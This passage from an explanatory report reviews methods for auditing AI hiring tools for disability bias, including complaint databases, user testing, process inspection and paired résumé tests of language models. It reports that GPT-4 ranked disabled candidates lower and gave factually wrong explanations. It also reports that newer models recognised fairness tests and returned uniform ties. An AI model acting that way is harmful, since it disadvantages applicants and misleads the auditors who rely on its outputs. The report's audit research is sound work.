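| Count, approximate, β = 3 | 70 (March 30) | 324 (May 18) |
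| Betting, β = 2 | 61 (March 23) | 241 (May 8) |
| Betting, β = 3 | 80 (April 5) | 302 (May 15) |
| Count, exact, β = 2 | 69 (March 28) | 530 (May 30) |
| Count, exact, β = 3 | 111 (April 20) | 612 (June 6) |

Every test flagged the men aged 18–29 first. The younger group came later at least partly because regulators did not authorize a vaccine for children aged 12–15 until May 10.

This is a good result, since 34 to 111 reports is a small number for a national vaccination program. But the researchers knew which side effect to look for. They suggest that an administrator at the time could have learned this from accounts of individual patients that doctors published in early 2021. The administrator could then have used the database to identify who was most at risk.

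The setting also had advantages that hiring lacks. Myocarditis is a medical diagnosis, doctors had a duty to report it, and the government knew roughly how many people of each age and sex had received the vaccine. But it published the figures for age and sex separately, so the researchers had to estimate the share of recipients who were, for example, males aged 12–17 by multiplying the share who were that age by the share who were male.

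### Mortgage denials

A second experiment used 2019 data on home loan applications at three large American lenders. The harm was the denial of a loan to an applicant with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. An earlier investigation had found racial disparities in loan approvals even after accounting for applicants' finances.

No complaint database existed for these loans, so Dai and colleagues simulated one. They tried three patterns of reporting by rejected applicants. In the first, applicants with better finances were more likely to report. In the second, everyone reported. In the third, those with the worst finances were most likely to report, so many reports did not describe the harm the researchers were looking for.

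The next table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports. The relative risk is the true figure for the first group the test flagged.

| Who reports | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | Relative risk | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone denied a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
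| Mainly applicants with the worst finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The betting test found groups at considerably higher risk under all three patterns. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 identified worse harm but required 11 to 26 times as many reports. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which the method allows without new data.

The approximate count test was faster but less reliable. With β at 1.6 and reports mainly from the applicants with the worst finances, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. These groups were over-represented in the reports but had not suffered much more of the harm than other applicants.

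The researchers compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, leaving out any group with less than 0.1% of applicants. Blind applicants, at 0.2%, would have been included, but blind women would not if they made up less than half of that group.

### Disabled applicants in a complaint database

The method requires a reliable figure for each group's share of users, and employers seldom have one for disabled applicants. A wrong figure can make a disparity appear where none exists. In the Australian public service, for example, the disabled share was 5.8% in personnel records but 12.5% in the anonymous survey. Suppose people are as willing to disclose a disability in a complaint database as they were in the survey, and the administrator takes the share of users from personnel records. Disabled people would then appear over-represented by a factor of about 2.2 even if the tool treated everyone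 alike, and a test with β set to 2 would eventually flag them.

Asking users and people who report the same question about disability, in the same way, would reduce this error. An anonymous survey of applicants would be enough, because the method needs only the group's share and not each person's outcome. This is an important advantage over an impact-ratio audit.

Each report must also record the relevant characteristic. The vaccine database contained no information on race or ethnicity, so Dai and colleagues could not look for racial or ethnic differences. A hiring database could record how people use a computer, for instance whether they rely on a screen reader or use only a keyboard, rather than only whether they are disabled. That would reveal less about their health and group together people who face the same obstacle.

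The hardest problem is that many people don't know that a tool has harmed them. A blind applicant knows that the game did not work, but someone whose facial expressions lowered a video score receives the same rejection letter as everyone else. Mobley had to infer automation from the time an email arrived, and Workday now argues that most of the people who joined the age claim can't show that its features scored them. A complaint database will therefore be much better at finding visible obstacles than hidden unfair scores.

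### When people report unequally

Harmed people may not report the harm for the same reasons that employees keep a disability private, or because they are busy looking for work. A reporting form that does not work with a screen reader would prevent complaints from screen reader users, who have the most to report about a tool with the same flaw.

Differences in reporting rates can be large enough to hide a severe harm. If blind applicants are harmed at three times the average rate but file a quarter as many reports per harm, they file reports at 3 × 0.25, or 0.75, times the average rate. They would look safer than average, and collecting more reports would only make that false result look more certain. A database that has flagged no group is therefore poor evidence that a tool is fair. It would also flag no group if the tool harmed every group at the same high rate, because the method compares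 each group with the average.

Publicity can also distort the record by inflating the number of reports. Many blind applicants might report within a week of a news story about them, some about the same incident. The basic version of the method treats reports as independent draws from a stable source. Dai and colleagues say it can work with weaker assumptions, but an administrator would still have to remove duplicates and notice that reporting had changed.

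Reports alone can't show how much groups differ in their willingness to complain. Dai and colleagues describe estimating reporting rates as a separate research problem. For a small group, an administrator could contact a sample of applicants, ask whether they had trouble with the tool, and check how many of those who did had reported it. Even a rough estimate would help the administrator choose β.

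### The charge that complaints are anecdotes

Skeptics may dismiss complaints as anecdotes, and they have a good statistical reason to be suspicious. Among millions of applicants, some will have very long runs of rejections by chance, and they are the most likely to complain. If 100,000 people each sent 100 applications, each with a 7.6% chance of success, about 37 people would be rejected every time.

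The objection is strong when a complaint reports only a bad outcome that fair treatment could also produce. It is much weaker when the complaint documents a cause, such as a silent screen reader or the miscoding of cerebral palsy in Arkansas, because chance doesn't explain those failures. The ADA also protects individuals, so a vendor can't answer a documented screen-out by saying it happened to only one person.

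Dai and colleagues add that people often can't tell whether their experience was unusual until they compare it with others'. Collecting reports systematically and comparing them with a known population partly answers the objection, as drug and vaccine regulators have long recognized. The EU's AI Act lets people complain to regulators about breaches of its rules, and a Canadian standard on accessible AI calls for a public registry of harms.

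A complaint can be worth acting on even if it proves nothing, because an investigator can use it to decide where to look. Two reports that the memory game was silent might be too few to establish over-representation, but they identify a specific fault in a specific product that anyone with a screen reader can check.

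## Interviews, user testing and inspection of the process

Before using the memory game, an employer could interview blind people about similar tests, watch a few of them try the game, or inspect it and notice that it requires sight. These methods produce process evidence, which shows what a procedure demands of people and how it reaches a result. They can reveal a barrier even when a group is too small for a significance test.

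### Why these studies need variety more than numbers

Estimating how many applicants a tool excludes requires a large random sample, but finding a barrier requires at least one participant who would run into it, and random sampling is a slow way to find that person. In the running example, 15 people drawn at random from all 10,000 applicants would include a blind person only about 3% of the time, while 15 drawn from the 200 disabled applicants would include one about 80% of the time. A researcher who deliberately recruits people who use computers in different ways, such as with a screen reader, with captions or by keyboard alone, can find the problem with a single blind volunteer.

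One volunteer is enough only because the game stops everyone who depends on a screen reader. If a barrier stops a share q of the people who use a computer in a certain way, and n of them try the tool, then:

chance of observing the barrier = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the game failed with only 30% of screen reader setups, five testers would have an 83% chance of finding the fault. If it failed with 5%, five testers would have a 23% chance, and it would take 45 testers to reach 90%. Small studies are therefore good at finding common barriers but can't rule out occasional ones.

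### Interviews with disabled job seekers

In an interview study, researchers ask a small number of people broad questions, label passages in the transcripts by topic, and group the labels into themes. The researchers learn what happened to people and why, including problems they had not thought to ask about.

*Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, combined interviews with a practical trial. Its 17 participants had a wide range of disabilities. Eleven did hourly work or planned to look for it, and six were lawyers or law students. They tried up to eight simulated hiring tests on two test-preparation websites and then discussed them in an hour-long interview. A researcher helped them find the tests but not complete them.

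Nine of the 17 could not finish at least one test because of their disability, and seven more scored below the fifth percentile on at least one.

| Test | Participants | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic game | All 17 | 7 could not finish, 9 scored below the 5th percentile |
| Arithmetic game | 7 with vision disabilities | 2 finished, in the 1st and 3rd percentiles |
| Attention test | 7 with vision disabilities | 1 finished |
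| Judgment in work situations | 7 with cognitive disabilities | 1 could not finish, 4 scored in the bottom quarter |
| Recognizing emotions in photographs | All 17 | 2 could not finish, the rest averaged 31 out of 100 |

These scores don't prove that disability caused every poor result. Everyone in the study was disabled, so there was no comparison group. A percentile is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the people whose scores set the norm had practiced the game.

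The interviews revealed some of the harms that aggregate statistics cannot detect. Most participants who were blind or had low vision said their screen readers could not interpret the tests. One kept going back because they could not tell whether they had missed a question. A colorblind participant struggled to read the instructions against the background, and a deaf participant wanted them in American Sign Language, their first language. One website offered 25% more time and the other offered no accommodation, so neither addressed these problems.

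The evidence about the video interview is weaker. Its facial expression software labeled only one of 14 participants "happy" in any answer, and it labeled that person's other seven answers "disgust". But Luria and colleagues had no figures for people without disabilities, and the software might seldom label anyone "happy". They also could not confirm that employers use exactly the same tests as the practice websites.

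Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Surveilling Suitability*, studied AI video interviews, in which applicants record answers for software to assess. The researchers held five focus groups with 11 disabled people and interviewed eight others. They recruited participants through advocacy groups, personal contacts, referrals and online communities such as Reddit. All 19 lived in the United States and had looked for work in the previous three years, but only nine had taken an AI interview.

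Participants used ordinary interviews to judge whether an employer would treat them well. One woman with cerebral palsy noticed whether interviewers offered her the elevator as well as the stairs. Recorded interviews remove such clues, a loss that selection rates can't measure. Applicants also can't see signs of prejudice that might lead them to complain, which helps explain why complaint records miss unfair automated scores.

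### Interviews with recruiters

Job seekers can't usually see how an employer has set up an AI hiring tool, so Sheard (2025) interviewed people who could for *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*. Between March 2022 and March 2023 she spoke to 23 people in Australia: 18 recruiters, two careers coaches, an AI expert and two employees of an AI developer. Thirteen of the recruiters had used AI hiring systems. She found the interviewees through LinkedIn, her own contacts and referrals.

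Recruiters often chose important settings themselves. One recruiter gave applicants 30 seconds for warm-up questions on video and two minutes for questions about their past behavior. Two employers can therefore create different barriers with the same product, and a vendor's test of the default settings may not apply to either.

Every recruiter who had used these systems said disabled applicants could ask for adjustments, but participants reported that applicants rarely did. Some applicants may not trust the employer or may want to prove they can manage. A coach for disabled job seekers gave a simpler explanation, which is that applicants are asked on the application form whether they need adjustments before they are told what the assessment involves. An employer that receives no requests therefore can't conclude that nobody needed adjustments.

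The same coach described an autistic student with excellent grades who had failed to get past about 23 psychometric tests. He also said employers using the same vendor shared applicants' scores, and that applicants had to wait 12 months to retake the assessment. This resembles the reuse of game results at pymetrics, but it is one coach's account. Sheard interviewed no job applicants, so most of what her participants said about disabled people's difficulties was secondhand or hypothetical.

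Her interviews also show why dropout figures need an explanation. Two recruiters reported that many candidates from non-English-speaking backgrounds abandoned their AI assessments, about 50% in one system and 90% in the other. The first recruiter blamed a lack of motivation, while the second stopped using the system. A short conversation with ten candidates who had quit might have shown whether they lost interest, ran out of time or could not understand the instructions.

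### Testing by disabled users

Interviewees can report only the problems they noticed. In a user test, a researcher watches people try the tool with their own assistive technology and settings, and records where they get stuck. One blind participant in the study by Luria and colleagues managed to play a game about inflating a balloon by having their screen reader recognize text in an image of the screen, then simulating mouse clicks on the buttons. A record of scores would show only that a blind person had completed the game, not that they had to use a fairly advanced technique that other applicants might not know.

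Automated accessibility checkers are a cheaper alternative, but *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* (2025) notes that their coverage is inconsistent. The researchers had 15 screen reader users, 11 of them completely blind, test a system they had built to make web pages easier to navigate. They deliberately chose an unfamiliar shopping site, which is sensible because regular customers may have learned to get around a barrier that would stop a newcomer. The same precaution suits hiring tests, which most applicants see for the first time. Participants used several screen readers, which can handle the same page differently.

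A user test can reveal a barrier that appears only after another one is fixed. Suppose the vendor of the memory game adds a text description to each card, and a checker confirms that every card has one. But the game shows 12 cards for six seconds, and a screen reader takes about one second to read each description. A blind tester would hear only about half the descriptions before the cards disappeared. The vendor would then know that it also has to change the time limit.

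The choice of testers affects what a user test can find. Whittaker, Alper and colleagues (2019), in *Disability, Bias, and AI*, point out that assistive devices are not equally available or affordable to everyone who could benefit from them. Volunteers with good equipment and years of practice may complete a test that someone who lost their sight last year cannot. If experienced testers fail, most other users probably will too, but beginners may fail even when experienced testers succeed.

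Like complaints, user tests are better at finding obstacles than unfair scores. An autistic tester may finish a video interview and never learn that the software marked them down for avoiding eye contact. To find that out, the researcher would need to see the scores and know how the software calculated them.

### Audits led by the people affected

Researchers usually choose the tasks and questions in interviews and user tests, but in a participatory audit, the people a system affects help decide what to examine and what counts as harm. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) presents participatory audits as a response to two weaknesses of expert audits. Experts must use their own judgment when a standard is ambiguous, and the market for audits may discourage them from challenging the status quo.

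Ordinary users can also find failures that experts miss, especially those that depend on an unusual context or way of using a system, according to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026). *WeAudit* (2025) cites a study by Mack and colleagues in which disabled people reviewed pictures from AI image generators. They identified several stereotypes, such as showing disabled people mainly as wheelchair users and as sad, lonely and inactive. Software could count how often wheelchairs appear in a large set of pictures, but someone first has to recognize that this is worth counting.

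It is less clear how much participatory audits add to a good technical audit. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), 16 queer participants worked in groups to examine four case studies inspired by existing AI systems. They all came from one conference and worked in related fields, and each group had only 30 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the results with a non-participatory audit, so they can't show that their approach found harms such an audit would have missed. A fair comparison would give the same system to a community group and a technical team, then check which of the reported problems were real.

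### What a hiring tool demands

Process inspection can begin before anyone has used the tool. The inspector lists the things an applicant must do to get a good score, checks whether the job requires each one, and works out who would fail. The next table applies this to demands in common hiring tools. Many of the examples come from Sheard's participants, who were mostly predicting problems and had not measured them.

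| Demand | Where it appears | Who may fail or lose points | Whether a job needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | Picture games, tests with photographs | Blind people and people with low vision | Sometimes, as in checking the color of paint |
| Speed | Timed tests, short recording limits | People with anxiety, speech impediments or limited dexterity | Sometimes, as in emergency dispatch |
| Speech that software can transcribe | Video interviews scored from a transcript | People who stutter, some deaf people, people with unfamiliar accents | Seldom, since coworkers may understand speech that software can't |
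| Eye contact | Video interviews that analyze faces | Autistic people and blind people | Seldom |
| An unbroken work history | Résumé filters | People who took time off for illness or to raise children | Seldom, since an employer can test current skills directly |

Documents can reveal requirements that applicants can't see. According to Sheard, HireVue converts spoken answers to text before scoring them. The company reports that its transcription gets under 10% of words wrong on average for English speakers in the United States, but 22% for non-native speakers from China. An inspector can conclude that the tool requires speech similar to its training data. The figures don't show how many points a speaker loses, because some errors may not affect the score.

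An inspector can read the questions in a personality test. The ACLU of Florida argues that many such tests ask about traits that have little to do with the job but are closely linked to autism, depression and anxiety. The ACLU has filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission alleging that the vendor Aon deceptively markets discriminatory tests as "bias-free". The questions alone are good evidence of a risk, but proving that autistic applicants score lower would require their test results.

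The reasoning behind process inspection resembles the capability approach in political philosophy, which the economist Amartya Sen and others developed. As *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) explains, supporters of this approach argue that measuring people's resources can hide injustice, because people differ in what they can do with them. An employer that gives every applicant the same game and the same ten minutes has distributed its resources equally, but a blind applicant cannot use them to show a good memory.

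### Inspecting the memory game

Suppose the employer in the running example is hiring people to answer customers' phone calls and wants them to remember what callers say. An inspector opens the game and finds that a player must see the cards, point at them accurately, respond before a timer runs out, and remember where each card was. Only memory is clearly part of the job, and even that matches imperfectly because the job requires memory for speech rather than for positions on a screen.

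The inspector then follows a blind applicant through the game:

1. The applicant opens the game with a screen reader.
2. The cards are pictures without text descriptions, so the screen reader has nothing to read.
3. The applicant can't identify or choose a card and scores zero.
4. The employer requires a score of 90%, so it rejects the applicant.

This sequence doesn't depend on how good the applicant's memory is or how many blind people apply, so the inspector can predict that none of them will advance. If the employer estimates how many blind people will apply, it can also predict how many it will exclude. The impact-ratio audit did not detect this exclusion even after all 10,000 people had applied.

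Inspection is less precise about partial barriers. The need to point accurately will probably slow applicants with limited dexterity, but the inspector would have to watch some of them play to tell whether they will lose two points or fifty. A prediction of total failure can also be wrong. Someone who looked only at the balloon game's code might have predicted that no screen reader user could play it, but one participant found a way. A quick test with a few blind volunteers would check the prediction for the memory game.

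The inspection also suggests a better test. The employer could play a recorded call and ask applicants what the caller wanted, which is closer to the job and doesn't require sight. But a recording alone would exclude deaf applicants, who might be able to do the job with captioned calls, so the employer would also need to offer a captioned version and inspect both versions in the same way.

### How far a small sample can be trusted

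The participants in these studies don't represent disabled people in general. Twelve of the 19 people in the study by Kameswaran and colleagues had a mobility disability. Four were blind or had low vision, and none of those four had taken an AI interview. This sampling bias does little to weaken the evidence for a barrier that a researcher has observed.

The bias matters more for barriers a study missed. Kameswaran and colleagues stopped recruiting at "saturation", the point at which new participants mostly repeated what others had said. But no participant listed a hearing disability, so repetition among these 19 people doesn't show that the researchers had found the barriers deaf applicants face, such as the missing subtitles that D.K. alleged. A better stopping rule would also require at least a few participants for each way of using the tool.

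Another objection is that these studies can't estimate how common a problem is. Nine of Luria and colleagues' 17 participants (53%) could not finish at least one test. Even if the 17 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 77%. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) found that about a third of participants in its own research had difficulty accessing job applications and screening assessments. The two figures cover different people and different degrees of difficulty, so an employer can't use either to estimate how many of its applicants its own test will exclude.

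If a barrier is complete, the employer only needs to estimate how many applicants would face it, as with the 20 blind applicants. A partial barrier requires a larger user test or a survey, and the interviews can help the employer choose the survey questions.

### Researchers' influence and consultation without change

The results of qualitative research also depend on what researchers tell participants and how they interpret the answers. Kameswaran and colleagues showed participants a HireVue marketing video and told them that AI such as HireVue's analyzes facial expressions and vocal cues. But Sheard, citing a 2022 HireVue statement, reports that the company scores a transcript of what applicants say. Participants' worries about eye contact may therefore apply to other products but not to HireVue's.

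Researchers can reduce their influence on the findings by letting people use the real tool before explaining it, publishing their questions, and asking participants to check the conclusions. They can also hand more of the work to participants. *MonitrLLM* (2026) cites earlier research in which people without technical training led investigations of whole systems, with support in forming hypotheses, collecting evidence and communicating the results. Participants bring their own assumptions, so an audit is more convincing when a second group can repeat it.

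Finally, better interviews can't stop a company from consulting disabled people and then changing nothing. Kameswaran and colleagues want organizations that use AI hiring systems to set up oversight boards of disabled people, who would carry out regular audits and help fix the problems they find. A board may have little effect if the company is free to ignore its advice.

An employer that takes consultation seriously can decide in advance which findings would stop it from using a tool. For the memory game, it could agree not to launch if any tester cannot play it and has no equivalent alternative. It should also pay the same testers to try the repaired version. Otherwise the vendor might add the card descriptions and declare the game accessible while leaving the six-second limit in place.

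## Paired tests and adversarial search

A blind volunteer can show that the memory game doesn't work, but many hiring tools only process résumés, and nobody can watch how they evaluate them. A tester can still find out how such a tool treats disabled applicants by submitting invented applications. In a paired test, the tester submits two applications that differ in one feature and compares the outcomes.

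The number of people who happen to apply has constrained almost every audit so far. Paired tests remove this limit because testers write the applications themselves. A tester can write 20 or 20,000 applications from fictional blind people, and knows which ones they are without asking anyone to disclose a disability.

Pairing also removes other explanations for why only one applicant advanced. Two real applicants differ in education, experience and luck, any of which could be the reason, while two versions of the same résumé differ only in the line the tester changed.

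### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen résumés. An auditor takes 100 résumés and makes two versions of each. One lists membership in an association of blind professionals, and the other in a similar association unrelated to disability. The model evaluates all 200 versions separately.

| | Blind association version advances | Blind association version rejected |
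|---|---|---|
| Other version advances | 45 | 12 |
| Other version rejected | 2 | 41 |

In 86 of the pairs, the tool treated both versions alike. These pairs mostly show which résumés were strong and which were weak. *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* (Fay, 2020) explains that the test for paired data uses only the discordant pairs, in which the two outcomes differ. There are 14 discordant pairs here, and in 12 of them the version that mentions blindness got the worse outcome.

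If the changed line made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of two or fewer heads in 14 tosses is (1 + 14 + 91) ÷ 2¹⁴, or 0.65%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives 1.3%, so the gap is statistically significant.

An ordinary audit of the same results would not detect the disparity. The selection rates are 47% and 57%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.82, above the four-fifths threshold. A z-test that treats the two groups as separate samples gives 1.42, well below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level, because it includes the differences between strong and weak résumés as noise.

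*Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* (Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson, 2016) gives formulas for the number of pairs such a test needs. By the standard calculation, detecting a gap like this one with 80% power takes about 107 pairs, compared with about 390 people in each of two unpaired groups. If only 5% of pairs were discordant and the gap were a single percentage point, it would take about 3,900 pairs. Software can process that many pairs, but if 20 in every 10,000 applicants are blind, an employer would need almost two million applications to receive 3,900 from blind people.

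### One résumé and six disabilities

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The researchers started with the résumé of one of their team, a disabled graduate student in computer science. The control version left out everything related to disability. The enhanced version added a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a student panel and membership in a student organization, each of which named a disability. Together, these four items made up less than 7% of the résumé.

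The researchers gave GPT-4 a real advertisement for a student research job and told it to rank the two versions. They repeated this ten times for each of five disabilities and for the general word "disability". They also tried a customized version of GPT-4 instructed to avoid ableist bias and follow principles of disability justice.

| Disability named | Enhanced résumé ranked first, GPT-4 | Enhanced résumé ranked first, customized version |
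|---|---|---|
| "Disability" | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

If GPT-4 had chosen at random, the enhanced résumé would have come first 15 times or fewer in only about 1 in 15,000 such experiments. An equal split would still have been a poor result, because the enhanced résumé contained everything in the control plus an award and a scholarship. The instructions helped in most cases, but not in the depression case.

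The explanations GPT-4 produced for its rankings contained factual errors that a recruiter might have believed. They described the autistic candidate as having less leadership experience, although that résumé had an extra leadership award. They also described the research focus of the candidate with cerebral palsy as narrower, although both versions of the résumé listed the same research. These explanations may not reflect the true causes of the rankings.

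GPT-4 was also inconsistent. When the researchers gave it two identical copies of the control résumé, it declared a tie only seven times out of ten. Such random errors don't bias a paired test, since they should favor each version equally often, but they make a single ranking weak evidence. All 60 comparisons also used one résumé and one job. Ten repetitions are enough to establish reliably how GPT-4 ranked that autistic student for that job, but the researchers would need more résumés to learn how it treated autistic applicants in general.

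### Larger tests of language models

Later studies used far more cases. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, built 102,000 samples for 16 occupations and tested five fairly small models, including GPT-4o-mini. Each model had to choose among three candidates with the same name, sex, race and qualifications. One had answered "yes" to a question about disability, one had answered "no", and one had declined to answer.

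All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often in every occupation, so candidates who declined to say whether they had one were still at a disadvantage. Two of the models favored candidates who declined over those who answered "yes", and GPT-4o-mini did the reverse.

Forced choices exaggerate small preferences. When candidates are otherwise identical, a model with a slight preference can choose the same one every time. In a real applicant pool, differences in experience would usually outweigh that preference.

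Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, dealt with this by making the candidates unequal. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations, with 70,800 choices between two résumés for each model. A block near the top of each résumé stated the candidate's sex, race and disability status. The two candidates also differed in education, experience and skills, so the researchers used a regression to separate these effects:

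log odds of choosing candidate A = demographic differences × their weights + qualification differences × their weights + effect of being listed first

The 20 models trained to follow instructions had a weight of −0.066 on disability, meaning they chose disabled candidates about 6% less often than equally qualified candidates without a disability. In a contest between two such candidates, the disabled candidate would win about 48.4% of the time. An auditor who relied only on these contests would need about 7,200 of them to detect the gap with 80% power. The same models favored women by 13% and Black candidates by 8%.

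The 6% figure is an average across models, some of which favored disabled candidates. Wang and colleagues also compared ten instruction-trained models with earlier versions that had learned only to predict text. Instruction training made the disability penalty about two and a half times as large. In the one model family with public training data, safety examples that advocated equality for disabled people were 34% less common than those for gender and 40% less common than those for race. That is a plausible cause of the larger penalty, but the researchers did not test this by changing the data.

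Both of these large studies tested the label "disability" without naming a condition. A model might treat "has autism" more harshly than "has a disability", as GPT-4 did, and a test of the general label would miss the difference. Because the ADA limits questions about disability, a screening tool should also rarely receive such a label. The award and the student organization in Glazko and colleagues' résumé are closer to what a real tool processes.

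A paired test can also measure outcomes other than selection. Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, had six models write 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about candidates for jobs as teachers or software developers. Some candidates were blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, and the researchers also varied gender, nationality and caste. They looked for eight kinds of harmful language, such as treating a disabled person as childlike or as an inspiration. At least one kind appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, and widely used safety filters flagged none of those conversations.

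That figure depends on a broad definition of harm. One example is the remark that disabled people can be as productive as anyone else "with the right tools", which some readers would consider supportive. The study also did not measure whether the candidates got the job. But the language of a model's summary may influence a recruiter who reads it, even if the model assigns no score.

### Field experiments with employers

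Researchers tested human employers this way long before language models. In a correspondence experiment, they send fictitious applications to real job openings and count the replies. *The Disability Employment Puzzle* (Ameri, Schur and colleagues, 2018) reports one of the largest such experiments on disability and is the source of the 26% gap that Trewin cites. The researchers applied for 6,016 accounting jobs. A third of the cover letters disclosed a spinal cord injury, a third disclosed Asperger's syndrome, and a third mentioned no disability. The researchers chose accounting because neither condition should make someone less productive at it.

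Employers showed interest in 6.58% of the applicants without a disability and 4.87% of those with one. According to the 2015 working paper version, the two disabilities had almost the same effect, and better qualifications did not help. The gap was 34% for experienced accountants and much smaller for beginners. It was concentrated among private companies with fewer than 15 employees, which the ADA does not cover. Applicants with a disability received 11% fewer invitations to interview, a stricter measure, but that difference could have been due to chance.

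Each employer received only one application, so the study compared randomly assigned groups rather than matched pairs. Because reply rates were so low, it needed thousands of applications. A tenth as many applications, with the same reply rates, would have given a z-statistic of about 0.9.

Ameri and colleagues describe a Belgian experiment that did use pairs. Stijn Baert sent two applications to each of 768 openings, and one application in each pair disclosed blindness, deafness or autism. Employers responded positively to the disabled applicants 47% less often. In the United Kingdom, Antinyan, Burn and Jones applied for about 4,000 accounting jobs and found a 15% gap for wheelchair users, which varied considerably by occupation (*Productivity Signals and Disability-Related Hiring Discrimination*, 2024).

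These experiments cover few disabilities. Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe (2025), in *Disability discrimination in hiring*, reviewed 69 hiring experiments published since 1972. Of the 28 that collected new data by submitting applications, 14 tested wheelchair users, and all 14 found a significant disadvantage. One of the 14 was the GPT-4 study, whose résumé mentioned cerebral palsy but no wheelchair. Only four of the 28 tested blindness or poor vision, and none tested epilepsy. Such tests don't require many real applicants with a condition, but testers still have to think of the condition before they can test it.

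Wang and colleagues compare their 6% penalty with a figure of 41% for human employers, from a meta-analysis of many such experiments. Language models may well discriminate less than people do, but the comparison is rough because an employer can ignore every application, whereas the models had to choose one of two. A small penalty could also do more damage if thousands of employers used the same model, since an applicant rejected by one employer would face the same preference at the next.

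### Differences and ties that the test itself creates

A difference in results between two versions may come from something other than the feature the tester meant to vary. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' salary estimates for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The average estimate was 1–3% higher for the male versions in every comparison. But the versions also differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the male ones and "empathetic" in the female ones. With the same wording in both, where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

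Glazko and colleagues' result has a similar weakness. Their enhanced résumé added a panel on diversity as well as a disability, and GPT-4 often described that candidate as focused on diversity work. The researchers checked that GPT-4 did not penalize extra awards unrelated to disability, but a control résumé with a panel for another group of students would have shown more clearly whether the disability or the diversity work explained the result.

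Newer models create the opposite problem, because they may recognize the test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When the same profile was presented under four names that suggested different races, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models usually called it a test of fairness or bias.

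Those ties are not evidence of fairness, because the models also tied every time the profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by comparing profiles of different quality and rotating the names, so that each race had strong and weak profiles equally often. The models then rarely described it as a fairness test. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant demographic gap after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank at least as much as any demographic difference measured on that task.

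To test whether their method could detect bias, the researchers also added disparities of known size to some of the results. The method recovered a large disparity accurately (0.48 standard deviations when the true figure was 0.50) but could not reliably distinguish the smallest ones from zero. An auditor who reports no difference should always run this check, because it shows how large a difference the test would have missed. The study varied only names, so it doesn't show how current models treat disability.

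Results also go out of date quickly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly* (2026) tested 14 models released over three years, each on 24,024 pairs of applications, and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between older and newer generations. GPT-4's treatment of an autistic student in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about the models employers use now, and a vendor that updates its model needs to repeat the test.

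### Barriers that a résumé line cannot test

All these experiments measure how an employer or a model responds to information about a disability, but the memory game receives no such information. If an auditor submitted 10,000 pairs of applications that differed only in whether they mentioned blindness, and the same sighted person played the game for both, every pair would tie. Even a flawless paired test would therefore fail to detect that the game shuts out every blind applicant.

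To find this barrier, the tester has to change how the applicant uses the game. The tester could write a program that remembers every card perfectly and have it play once with a mouse and once with only the keyboard. If it scores 100% with the mouse and zero with the keyboard, memory can't explain the difference. The tester could then add a delay before each move and increase it until the score falls below the required 90%, which would show how much delay the game allows.

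But a program would not find the workaround that let one blind participant finish the balloon game, or get tired, or misunderstand the instructions. Testing by disabled users is still necessary to find out how the barrier affects people.

Using a language model to play a disabled applicant is riskier, because the model may rely on stereotypes. In one of Phutane and colleagues' conversations, a hiring manager remarks that "being blind would actually make him more cautious and detail-oriented". Testing a tool with an applicant based on that belief would show how the tool treats a stereotype of a blind person. Disabled people can check such profiles before anyone uses them.

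Paired tests can also miss part of the harm. Glazko and colleagues point out that many disabled job seekers have gaps in their qualifications because of unequal opportunities. Two résumés with identical work histories can't show what happens to someone who took two years off for treatment. The tester needs another pair that differs only in the two-year gap. If the tool rejects only the version with the gap, that supports a claim like Jill Hughes's against Workday, even if the word "disability" has no effect on the tool's decisions.

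Testers also need access to the tool. Glazko and colleagues ruled out LinkedIn because creating accounts for invented people would have violated its terms. An outside auditor may be able to test a general-purpose model but not the version a vendor has configured for an employer.

### Searching for failures

A paired test begins with a suspected cause. In an adversarial search, people or software look for any input on which a system fails and use each result to decide what to try next. AI developers call this red-teaming. A random sample of 1,000 résumés might contain nothing unusual, but a searcher can deliberately test résumés with long gaps, unusual layouts or several part-time jobs.

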